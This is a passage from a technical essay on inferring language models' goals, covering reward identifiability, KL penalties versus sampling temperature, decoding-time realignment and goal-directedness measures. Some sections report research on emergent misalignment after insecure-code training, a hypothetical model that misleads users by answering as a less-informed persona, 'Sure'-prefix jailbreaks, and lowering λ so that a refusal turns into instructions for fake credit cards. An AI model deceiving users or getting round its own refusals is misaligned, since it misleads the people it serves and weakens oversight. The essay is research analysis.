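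More recent theory still treats the temperature as known. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) gives error bounds for finite data and uses a least-squares rule to pick one reward from the many that fit. The paper presents the rule as a way of choosing a representative, so it doesn't establish that the agent has this reward rather than another.

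### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

These theorems all assume that the observer knows the general rule linking rewards to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They call the rule a planner, which maps a reward function to behaviour and includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer sees the behaviour perfectly and has to infer both the planner and the reward function from it.

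Any reward can fit the observed behaviour, since a planner could produce that behaviour whatever the reward. The pairs of gap and temperature in the tea example are a small subset of the possible explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an assistant does without knowing the reward, some reward function would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

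A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward together. They prove that three odd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be:

- The agent follows its behaviour by rote and has a reward of zero everywhere.
- The agent greedily maximises a reward of 1 for doing exactly what it does.
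- The agent greedily minimises the negative of that reward.

The proof requires a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as taking a maximum or reversing a sign.

They also prove that any explanation has a counterpart of about the same length, in which both the planner and the reward have the opposite sign. In the tea example, the counterpart is a gap of −1 at a temperature of −0.5. Dividing the gap by the temperature still gives 2, so the program still chooses tea 88 per cent of the time, but in this explanation tea has the lower reward and the program favours lower rewards.

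The argument is weaker for the explanation a sensible person would give. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this explanation is longer than the odd ones because it has to specify each bias in detail. For instance, it would have to account for why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But complicated behaviour may have no short description, and the shortest program that produces it might compute it from the agent's real planner and real reward. The rote explanation would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, because it would need that same program to generate the behaviour. Simplicity might then favour the sensible explanation, though it would be at most a few symbols shorter than its mirror image, and that difference could depend on the programming language.

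Someone who only wants to predict the agent's behaviour can use either explanation. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, compares this to a physicist who could use either general relativity or a rival theory that makes identical predictions. But someone who wants to act on the agent's preferences has to choose, because they should serve the program tea under one explanation and keep tea away from it under its mirror image.

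The choice of explanation also matters when someone changes the planner. Suppose a tester has seen a chatbot under only one sampler. If the sampler is part of the planner, a new sampler may change the behaviour a great deal, but under the rote explanation the tester has no reason to expect any change. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs some assumptions that don't come from the behaviour. For a language model, some of these can come from knowing how engineers built it.

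### What the reference model changes

According to Skalse and Abate, a wrong temperature does not change the ranking of options, but in their set-up the agent's choices depend only on its rewards. A language model trained with reinforcement learning also keeps tendencies from its reference model, because training applies a penalty of strength β for moving away from that model. The reward and the temperature therefore affect its behaviour in different ways.

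Write π₀(y) for the probability that the reference model gives to output y, and r(y) for the reward. Training looks for new probabilities π(y) that maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the reference. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the whole expression into

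−β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/(π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The quantities π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to one, so they aren't probabilities. If Z is their sum, dividing by Z gives proper probabilities:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The expression to maximise is now β log Z − β KL(π, π*). The choice of π doesn't affect the first term. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π* is the optimum. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) start from the formula for π* in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, and note that Z is impractical to compute because it is a sum over all possible texts. In practice, training adjusts a network's weights and only approximates the optimum.

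For two outputs, the optimum and a sampler with temperature T together give

log-odds = (1/T) × [log of the reference odds + reward gap/β]

In this formula β divides only the reward gap. The sampling temperature divides everything, including the habits that the model inherited from the reference.

Suppose a reference model answers a vague request immediately with probability 0.8 and asks a question first with probability 0.2. The reward for asking is 1 higher than the reward for answering. With β = 1, asking gets a weight of 0.2 × 2.718, or 0.544, and answering keeps its weight of 0.8, so the trained model asks about 40 per cent of the time. The table shows how this percentage changes under other settings.

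| Model | Sampler | Asks a question first |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | T = 1 | 20% |
| Trained, β = 1 | T = 1 | 40% |
| Trained, β = 0.5 | T = 1 | 65% |
| Trained, β = 1 | T = 0.5 | 32% |
| Trained, β = 1 | T = 2 | 45% |
| Trained, β = 1 | Greedy | 0% |
| Trained, β = 0.5 | Greedy | 100% |

The reward favours asking in every trained model in the table. With β = 1, however, the model usually answers immediately, and an observer would probably conclude that its training had favoured answering. Halving β reverses the apparent preference, even though the reward is the same. The reversal occurs at a β of about 0.72, where the effect of the reward cancels the reference model's 4 to 1 odds in favour of answering.

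Lowering the temperature has the opposite effect. The rate of asking drops from 40 to 32 per cent, and to zero under greedy decoding, so an engineer who lowered the temperature to bring out what training taught the model would make it ask less often. This happens because, at β = 1, the model's inherited tendency to answer still outweighs the reward for asking, and a lower temperature makes the more likely option even more likely. An observer who treated the model as a softmax chooser with no reference would infer a reward for answering. Correcting the temperature would change the size of this inferred reward but not its sign.

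Access to the reference model helps distinguish a change in β from a change in temperature. The clearest evidence comes from choices that don't affect the reward. Suppose the reference prefers "Sure" to "Certainly" by 3 to 1 and the reward is the same for both. Halving β leaves the odds at 3 to 1, but halving the temperature makes them 9 to 1. If "Certainly" almost disappears as the questions become rarer, the sampler is the more likely cause.

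If we observe only one choice, even comparison with the reference model may not show whether the preference is stronger or the temperature lower. A fall in asking from 40 to 32 per cent could come from halving the temperature or from raising β from 1 to 1.63. The test also needs a pair of outputs that the reward scores equally. "Sure" and "Certainly" would not qualify if the reward favoured text to which the reference model assigns high probability, the kind of reward for which the power distribution is optimal, because that reward would also sharpen "Sure" over "Certainly".

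Even exact probabilities from both models aren't enough to work out the size of the reward. Taking the logarithm of the optimum gives r(y)/β = log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + log Z. In the example, the log-ratio is about 0.70 for asking and −0.30 for answering, so r/β differs by 1. The reward gap could be 1 with β = 1, or 10 with β = 10. The developers know β because they set it, but outsiders usually don't. Z also differs between prompts, so we can use the log-ratios to compare only answers to the same prompt.

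### Changing β after training

Finding a good penalty β once meant training a separate model for each value. In 2024 Liu and colleagues showed how to approximate the other models using only the reference model and one trained model. Their method, decoding-time realignment, uses the ratio π*(y)/π₀(y), which is proportional to exp(r(y)/β). Raising this ratio to a power λ, multiplying by π₀(y) and rescaling gives the optimum for a penalty of β/λ, even when the reward is unknown.

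In the question example, training at β = 1 raised the probability of asking from 0.2 to 0.405 and lowered the probability of answering from 0.8 to 0.595. With λ = 2, the weight of asking is 0.2 × (0.405/0.2)², or about 0.82, and that of answering is 0.8 × (0.595/0.8)², or about 0.44. The mixture therefore asks 65 per cent of the time, exactly as often as the model trained at β = 0.5.

For longer texts, the method works one token at a time. It runs both models on the text so far and adds λ times the trained model's token scores to (1 − λ) times the reference model's. A softmax then turns the mixed scores into probabilities. The result is the reference model at λ = 0 and the trained model at λ = 1. Above 1, it moves further from the reference model than the trained model does. The token-by-token version is an approximation because it rescales the probabilities at each token, while the exact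 formula rescales them once over whole texts. Low-temperature sampling differs from the power distribution in the same way.

Liu and colleagues compared the mixtures with retrained models. In a toy task that rewarded summaries of 40 to 50 tokens, both earned similar rewards and produced summaries of similar length. In a harder test, they trained T5-Large, a small Google language model, to summarise Reddit posts at β = 0.1, and another model judged summaries of 1,000 posts. Mixtures and retrained models performed similarly for values of λ from 0.5 to 10. Results from the mixtures also suggested that the original penalty was too strong, and retraining with a weaker one confirmed this.

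An example with the 7-billion-weight Zephyr model shows how much λ can change a system's apparent character. The prompt asks how to make a fake credit card. At λ = 0 the response lists the steps. At λ = 1/6 it disclaims support for crime, then gives a general overview. At λ = 1 it advises against the idea, and at λ = 10 it forbids it in garbled text with missing spaces. The same two sets of weights produce all four responses. In practice, the method is limited by the loss of coherence at high values of λ, and running two models doubles the time and memory needed.

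Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, later put the control inside a single model. They add one layer at the bottom of a network and train only that layer on human preferences. The system then runs the text both with and without the layer and mixes the resulting scores using a weight, λ. They compare λ to a temperature setting that users could adjust, but unlike temperature, λ strengthens what the preference training added and leaves the rest of the reference model's behaviour alone.

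Raising λ can also have side effects. In Qwen2.5-7B, raising it from 1 to 2 increased the win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, from 45.1 to 50.3 per cent. But it lowered the score for the second turn of a conversation from 6.70 to 5.58 out of 10, and accuracy on school mathematics problems from 72.7 to 65.5 per cent. The same change would therefore look like better alignment to a tester who used only Arena-Hard and like lower capability to one who used only the mathematics problems.

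*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used mixed scores as a training target. The reference was a DeepSeek reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights, and the trained model was a version that other developers had improved with reinforcement learning. After repeated training towards the mixture, the new model used 54.63 per cent fewer tokens than the reference with about the same accuracy, for example 81.4 against 80.2 per cent on the MATH-500 test. The version trained with reinforcement learning used only 33.86 per cent fewer tokens than the reference but scored 85.2 per cent, so the new model was briefer but lost most of the gain in accuracy.

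Together, these methods let engineers shift the strength of training from the weights to the run-time procedure or back. A company can train with a weaker penalty, or train with a stronger one and set λ to 2 when it runs the model. To the extent that the approximation holds, users would see the same behaviour either way.

### When the sampler is known code

The problem of inferring preferences from noisy behaviour may seem to apply to people but not to AI systems, because an engineer can read a chatbot's temperature in a configuration file, while economists can't look up a commuter's scale parameter.

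Knowing the sampler helps a great deal. If the temperature is T and the sampler removes no tokens, raising the observed odds to the power T gives the model's own odds. In the question example, the model asks 32 per cent of the time at T = 0.5, which means odds of 0.46 to 1. The square root is 0.68, which corresponds to the 40 per cent that the weights encode. Best-of-N sampling can also be reversed in simple cases. In the earlier example of a scorer that always prefers a trick, the 56 per cent rate under best-of-16 implies a rate of 5 per cent in the model itself. Someone with the weights can skip these calculations and read the probabilities directly. Users of a closed model may know neither the probabilities nor the settings, though they can sometimes recover the settings.

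Truncation removes information that cannot be recovered from the outputs. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the sampler uses top-p with p = 0.85. It keeps the first two, which then appear in two thirds and one third of the outputs. This preserves their odds of 2 to 1, but the third token never appears, and the outputs would look the same if its 0.1 were spread over a thousand tokens. An observer who knows p can conclude only that the missing tokens have a combined probability of at most 0.15, which is a very weak bound for a rare and dangerous behaviour.

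Greedy decoding loses still more, since it shows only the top token at each step. The formula of Cao and colleagues fails in both cases because it uses the logarithm of each action's probability, which is minus infinity when the probability is zero. Skalse and Abate expect a sensible algorithm to treat an action that never occurs as having a low but positive probability. The formula can then be calculated, but it uses a probability that was assumed rather than measured.

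A similar ambiguity remains in the weights even after an observer has removed the sampler's effect. The last layer of a typical language model multiplies its internal state by a table of weights to produce the token scores. Doubling every number in that table doubles the scores, which has the same effect as halving the temperature. So a model's weights can make it behave as if it were sampled at a low temperature, even when the temperature is set to 1.

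For a model that has only been pretrained, T = 1 has a clear meaning. Pretraining scores the model's probabilities at that temperature, so if the model has learned well, a token it gives a probability of 0.1 is right about one time in ten. Reinforcement learning weakens this connection because it may make the model more certain of rewarded outputs than their frequency in any corpus would justify. An observer then can't tell from the model's probabilities alone whether a confident choice came from a large reward or a small penalty for departing from the reference model.

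Knowing the sampler also doesn't tell us how to split the weights into a planner and a reward, because the configuration file describes only the code outside the network. A network that compares options internally, as some models do when they plan a rhyme, may contain its own search rule, with its own errors, as well as an objective.

The 40 per cent in the question example could have at least three different histories. The reference model may have asked 20 per cent of the time, with training then rewarding asking. It may have asked 60 per cent of the time, with a reward gap of 0.79 in favour of answering. Or the model may have learned to ask 40 per cent of the time by imitating people who did so, with no reward either way. These three models ask at the same rate as each other at every sampling temperature. Mixing each one with its own reference at λ = 2 separates them, because the rate of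 asking rises to 65 per cent in the first history, falls to 24 per cent in the second and stays at 40 per cent in the third.

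## Whether a goal belongs to the weights, the character or the whole system

In the K conversation, the same weights produced a strategic opening under beam search and an ordinary one under greedy decoding. Researchers disagree about whether the goals in such a case belong to the weights, to a character the model portrays, or to the whole running system, and some deny that there is an objective fact to find. The disagreement matters to engineers because each view suggests a different place to look for a problem.

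### Goals in the weights

On the weights view, a system has a goal if an internal representation of an outcome guides its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues take this view when they ask whether a program contains an internal search. Changing the sampler can then only reveal or hide a goal that the system already has.

A network computes the same internal states for a given text whichever sampler is used. So if a model acts strategically on a prompt under beam search but not under greedy decoding, its internal states just before the first word are identical in both cases, and any goal they contain is present in both.

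Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for goal representations in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model had to cross a grid drawn in text, one step at a time, to reach a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. The model made ten attempts at each grid, at temperature 0.7. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference. But when a grid contained a key and no door to unlock, the model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken steps in those grids were towards the key.

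The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states. The probes recovered a rough map of the model's position and the goal square, along with several planned steps. The states contained more information about the layout and later steps before the model wrote out its reasoning, and more about the next step afterwards.

In this experiment, nearly all the variation in the reasoning model's actions came from the sampled reasoning. Once the reasoning was complete, the model gave its chosen action a probability close to 1, so Arghal and colleagues had to estimate its uncertainty by counting actions across runs. A tester who changed the temperature only for the final action would see almost no effect and might wrongly conclude that the sampler was irrelevant.

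The main difficulty for the weights view is that a system can represent a goal without having it, just as a novelist can describe a murderer's plan in detail without intending to carry it out. In the grid experiment, the prompt supplied the goal, and the model had to represent it to follow the instructions, so the probes don't show that the weights contain a goal independent of the prompt. Probes can also find information that the model doesn't use, as a classifier did with the rhymes in Qwen3-32B.

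A defender can reply by proposing a causal test. If a goal belongs to the weights, it should still influence the output when the model writes as someone else, and suppressing the goal's representation should weaken that influence.

### Goals in a character

Starting in 2022, some AI safety researchers described language models as simulators. In their analogy, the model is like the laws of physics, and the characters in its text are like creatures living under those laws. A character can have goals that the model lacks, just as a fox wants to catch a rabbit but the laws of physics have no goals. The analogy fits pretraining, which rewards only accurate prediction.

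Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend this idea to commercial chatbots. In their account, initial training teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and later training selects and refines one called the Assistant. They think it may be a mistake to ascribe beliefs and goals to the network, but sensible to ascribe them to the Assistant, as readers do with characters in a story.

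Much of their evidence concerns how training in one area changes behaviour in others. Training a model to slip security flaws into code can make it say in unrelated conversations that it wants to harm people. The model doesn't become broadly hostile if the requests in the training examples ask for insecure code. The code is the same in both cases, but it suggests a malicious author only when nobody requested the flaws. In GPT-4o, researchers found an internal feature that strongly controls this effect and is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

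On the character view, changing the sampler can change which character speaks. Suppose the next few words would come from a candid speaker with probability 0.8 and from a schemer with probability 0.2. Greedy decoding picks the candid speaker, while plain sampling picks the schemer one time in five. The chosen words become part of the text, and the model tends to continue in the same voice, so a few early tokens can determine the character for a long conversation. Marks and colleagues describe this kind of effect in attacks that make a response begin with "Sure", after which the model usually goes on complying.

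One of their experiments makes it harder to separate the character from the network. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promised one task if a coin landed heads and another if it landed tails, cut off just before the result. In one version, heads meant an easy probability question and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. Although the model was writing the user's words, not the Assistant's, it continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The bias towards the preferred task appeared across 50 variants. Before its later training, the same model typically gave each result about 50 per cent of the time.

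The preference persists when the speaker changes, so this looks like the causal test that a defender of the weights view would want. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence settles the matter, and they offer other explanations. The Assistant's traits may carry over to every character, or the model may have learned to write stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer.

The character view has more trouble explaining a goal that no character has. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that is trained to keep users engaged and learns a simple routine for finding a character who holds the user's attention. None of the characters needs to want engagement. In another of their examples, a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Training rewards the model for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, so it answers those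 questions as Bob, which misleads the user even though neither character lies.

They reply that such a routine would probably be crude and that its aim would be easy to guess from the training. They add that the text at any moment would still come from a recognisable character. They also accept that much more reinforcement learning could produce goals unrelated to any character, and they are unsure how well their account will hold up.

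### Goals in the whole system

Best-of-N sampling can implement the engagement routine outside the weights, if the model drafts answers in several voices and a scorer keeps the most engaging one. Users could get the same answers either way, so it would be odd to say that the system seeks engagement only when the routine is in the weights. On the system view, the goal belongs to the whole running system, so replacing the sampler creates a new agent.

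An agent's boundary is partly a matter of choice. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) starts from a definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. The paper uses an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick may count as part of the person holding it or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. It also cites Jiang's analysis of a learning program built on a neural network, where the boundary could enclose only the last few layers, or the whole network and its random number generator.

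In a language model, whether the agent behaves randomly depends on whether it includes the random number generator used for sampling. The network alone gives the same list of probabilities every time it receives a given prompt, but the network and generator together may produce different text on each run.

The system view seems to count too many agents. If every change to the sampling settings creates a new agent, a company that tests its chatbot at temperature 0.7 and releases it at 0.8 has released an agent that nobody tested. It is also unclear why the system should include the sampler but not the user, whose replies also shape what happens.

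A defender can answer that the number of agents matters less than whether the test results still apply. A small change in temperature usually shifts the odds only slightly, so the old results remain a good guide. Switching from greedy decoding to beam search made the K opening go from never appearing to always appearing, so results from before that switch would no longer apply. An engineer also has a practical reason to draw the boundary around the weights and the run-time procedure, because the company can change both.

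Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system has a goal also depends on the observer's standard. Like Armstrong and Mindermann, they hold that observers need some principle for choosing among possible goals, because the behaviour doesn't supply one. One candidate is to choose the description that predicts best, but they leave open which principle to use.

### The case against measuring goals objectively

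*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It argues that a measurement shows how well an observer's formal model fits a system, rather than a property of the system alone.

Rajcic and Søgaard's argument against behavioural tests starts with a mouse looking for cheese. If there is no cheese, every path is equally good, so a mouse wandering at random does as well as one searching hard. The same is true if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. They accept that better definitions could handle such cases.

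They see a deeper problem in deciding how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Each more specific description adds a condition, and telling the descriptions apart requires precise definitions that are rarely available outside toy examples.

A second mouse makes the best move harder to calculate. If the first mouse moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or it may have a poor sense of smell, and the second mouse's best move depends on which is true. Each mouse has to model how the other models it. The computation that known methods need to solve such problems grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

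Looking inside the system avoids some of these difficulties, but Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that a goal has a recognisable internal form. Different systems can implement the same goal in different ways. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system, as when a mouse seeking cheese represents only something yellow. To test the idea, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained another classifier to identify a network's task from its raw weights, but it did no better than chance.

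A footnote in the paper calls sampling "bells and whistles" added to the model's probabilities. By the paper's argument, a new sampler changes only which description of the system fits best.

The experiment on raw weights is weak evidence against internal tests in general, because separately trained networks can compute the same function with very different weights, which makes a goal hard to find in the weights. Arghal and colleagues instead read the internal states of a single network as it worked, and found the location of the goal.

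The wider argument also has a gap, because descriptions that fit past behaviour equally well can still predict different behaviour after a change, as in the maze with red doors. Rajcic and Søgaard could reply that finer distinctions always remain and that somebody has to choose which changes matter. They want researchers to state the assumptions behind the measures, but they don't reject the measures outright. For safety testing, they would rather watch many agents interact in realistic simulations than search for goals inside a single agent.

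### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

One of the measures they criticise is maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024). It is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. MEG measures how much better a candidate goal predicts a system's choices than the assumption that the system chooses at random.

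The calculation starts with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. For every level of success, it finds the most random behaviour that achieves that level. For a single choice, this is a softmax with a parameter b, which multiplies the utilities and acts as the inverse of a temperature. (MacDermott and colleagues call it β, but here β is the training penalty.) The score uses whichever b predicts the observed choices best. With n options,

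MEG = max over b of E[log π_b(choice)] − log(1/n)

Here π_b(choice) is the probability that the softmax gives to the choice the system actually made.

In one example, a mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, so the softmax odds of moving towards it are exp(2b). These match the mouse's odds of 4 to 1 when b = log 2. The average log-probability is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always got the cheese would score 0.69.

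Doubling the utilities halves the best b and leaves the score unchanged, so MEG doesn't separate a strong preference from a low temperature. It doesn't show the direction of a preference either. A mouse that avoided the cheese 80 per cent of the time would also score 0.19, because MEG measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that giving a negative score to systems that do worse than chance would distinguish seeking the cheese from avoiding it.

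The score depends on the sampler because b reflects randomness from every source. Suppose the mouse is a language model whose weights assign a probability of 0.8 to moving towards the cheese.

| Sampler | Moves towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 67% | 0.06 |
| T = 1 | 80% | 0.19 |
| T = 0.5 | 94% | 0.47 |
| Greedy | 100% | 0.69 |

The weights are the same in every row, so in practice MEG scores the running system, even if the tester believes that goals belong to the weights. To compare two sets of weights, testers would have to fix the sampler by convention, as economists fix the scale of noise.

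MacDermott and colleagues saw a similar effect in a small simulated world with a cliff. They mixed random actions into the best policy, in proportions from 10 to 90 per cent, and its MEG score fell towards zero as the proportion rose. MEG assumes that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, but the random actions in this experiment were chosen without regard to how serious a mistake they would be. An earlier method by Orseau and colleagues assumes errors of this second kind, so the two methods can give different results for the same behaviour.

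The K conversation shows how the choice of target can mislead. Suppose the candidate goal is to open with K and the alternative is to repeat the user's statement. Plain sampling scores 0.37, and beam search scores 0.69. Greedy decoding also scores 0.69, because never choosing K is as systematic as always choosing it. MacDermott and colleagues warn against scoring a language model on its own text, because any deterministic system perfectly pursues its own outputs if the set of goals is flexible enough. A more informative target would be something the text affects, such as what the user does next.

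Other measures are meant to separate unwillingness from inability. A 2025 method by Everitt and colleagues estimates an agent's capabilities, then compares its behaviour with the best possible use of them. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines an "intention quotient", which measures how close an agent's behaviour comes to the best behaviour for a candidate goal. The paper also measures how much the agent could affect the result, as the gap between the best and worst behaviour. If there is no cheese, the gap is zero and the quotient is not evidence of intention. MEG gives every mouse a score of zero in this case.

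All these measures treat randomness as a departure from a goal, but a goal can also require randomness. *Math for AI safety* (2026) contrasts an agent that maximises a utility with one that has a goal distribution over possible futures. A utility maximiser never needs to act randomly, but an agent trying to match a distribution may have to. By that standard, plain sampling from a well-trained predictor is exactly right, while greedy decoding departs from the goal.

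*The Veto Variable* (2026) defends formal measures against the charge that attributing goals is mere interpretation. It argues that these measures state the interpretation openly and name the candidate goals. But it accepts that a high score shows only that the behaviour is close to maximising some objective, not that this objective is the agent's own. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) also accepts that there are generally many ways to interpret one system as an agent.

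### Which disagreements an experiment could settle

Each view gives its own account of a model that acts strategically under beam search but not under greedy decoding.

| View | What beam search did | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Revealed a goal, if there was one | Internal states before the first word |
| Character | Selected a more strategic character | Other traits that appear with the strategy |
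| Whole system | Created a new agent | The search rule and how far ahead it looks |
| No objective answer | Changed which description predicts best | Behaviour in realistic settings |

Some of the disagreement is only about words. Two engineers who knew the weights, the search program and its output for every prompt could still disagree about whether beam search had created a new agent or put the same model in a new program, and no experiment would settle the question.

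Much of the dispute about objectivity is also a disagreement about words. A MEG score depends on the utility function, the target and the sampler, much as a car's speed depends on the frame of reference. Two laboratories that agreed on all three should get the same score. Abel and colleagues would call that score frame-dependent, and Rajcic and Søgaard would say it isn't objective, but they could still agree about what the model will do next.

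Other disagreements lead to different predictions. An engineer could let beam search write the opening and then switch to greedy decoding. The strategy should stop if it depends on continued search, but continue if the opening has selected a strategic character. In the K conversation it would continue because K always follows K, even though nothing there resembles a personality. Supporting the character view therefore also requires evidence that related traits appear. For example, a chatbot that has begun to withhold information to win a negotiation should also become less candid when the user changes the subject.

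To test the weights view, researchers could suppress the model's internal representation of the later outcome before it produces the first word, as they did with "rabbit" in the couplet. If beam search then chose the strategic opening less often, the model's own foresight would be contributing to that choice. They could also keep the search and replace the network with a table of word frequencies from the same data. In the K conversation, a table with the same probabilities would give the same opening. If a real model's strategy disappeared with the table, the search rule alone could not explain the strategy, and an engineer would have reason to examine the weights as well.

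## Experiments that set better sampling against reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can take a language model from solving half of a set of mathematics problems to solving three quarters. The training may have taught the model to reason, or the model may already have given some probability to good solutions that ordinary sampling missed. Researchers can test the second explanation by using a better sampler on the base model (called the reference model in earlier sections).

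Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks each answer against a known solution or, for code, runs tests, and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The standard algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers to one problem, compares each reward with the group's average, and adjusts the model's weights to make above-average answers more probable and below-average ones less probable.

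### Many attempts at the same problem

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves B. Training has raised its average pass@1 across the two problems from 11 to 45 per cent. But with 128 attempts, the base model almost always solves A and has a 92 per cent chance of solving B. Its pass@128 is therefore 96 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the trained model.

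Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models with up to 32 billion weights. They sampled from both the base and trained versions at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them in mathematics, programming and problems about images. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell.

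With more attempts, a model is also more likely to reach the right number through bad reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the correct answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The base model had at least one soundly reasoned solution for 24 of the 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where guessing is close to impossible because the code has to pass a set of tests.

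The trained models' answers were less varied, which a change of sampler might correct. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its output had the same entropy as the base model's. Given many attempts, the trained model did slightly better than before but still worse than the base model, so at least some of the lost range was due to the weights.

They also argue that every line of reasoning in the trained models was already present in the base models. The direct evidence for this is more limited, coming from two problems in AIME, a hard American school maths competition, with 16 answers from each model. The base model assigned the trained model's answers about the same probability as its own more likely answers.

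A pass@k of zero can also result from the sampler, because top-p may remove a token that the solution needs. Even without truncation, a solution with a probability of one in 10,000 has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in 1,024 attempts. A zero score therefore doesn't show that a model, whether base or trained, lacks the ability.

With repeated sampling, base models can already solve many of the problems that reinforcement learning appears to make solvable. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) picked out 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model failed to solve under greedy decoding but solved after reinforcement learning. The base model solved 23.5 per cent of them in a single sampled attempt, and all 29 within 64 attempts.

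### Power sampling, step by step

Someone still has to recognise the right answer among the 64. Karan and Du wanted a single answer to each question, without any checker. Their target was the power distribution with α = 4. Their program uses the same rewriting procedure as in the K conversation, but applies it while the answer grows in blocks of 192 tokens:

1. Extend the text by one block, sampling from the base model at temperature 0.25.
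2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far and write a new ending from there, again at temperature 0.25.
3. Work out how much more probable the new version is than the old one under the power distribution, and correct for how readily step 2 produces each of them.
4. Keep the new version with a probability equal to the resulting ratio, or always if the ratio is 1 or more.
5. After ten rewrites, go back to step 1 for the next block.

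Suppose the base model gives a new ending 1.5 times the probability of the old one. The fourth power of 1.5 is about 5.1. Low-temperature rewriting already favours probable text, so suppose it produces the new ending four times as often as the old. The ratio is then 5.1 divided by 4, or 1.27, so the program keeps the new ending. If the program held the new ending and proposed the old one, the ratio would be 0.79, and it would accept the old ending 79 per cent of the time. On mathematics problems, this rewriting generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

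*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented example to show why power sampling might help. Asked for 2 + 2, a model plans with probability 0.4 and guesses with probability 0.6. Planning leads to the right answer 95 per cent of the time and guessing 55 per cent, so plain sampling is right 71 per cent of the time. At temperature 0.25, the model guesses more often, 83.5 per cent of the time, and its accuracy rises to only 74 per cent. Under the power distribution with α = 4, the model plans 55 per cent of the time and is right 86 per cent of the time. Planning benefits in the same way as K did, because nearly all of the probability after planning goes to one continuation.

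Karan and Du tested the method on three small models. MATH500 has 500 competition problems, HumanEval has 164 programming tasks, and GPQA has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with one answer per question.

| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B**, base | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
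| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B**, base | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |
| **Phi-3.5-mini-instruct**, base | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
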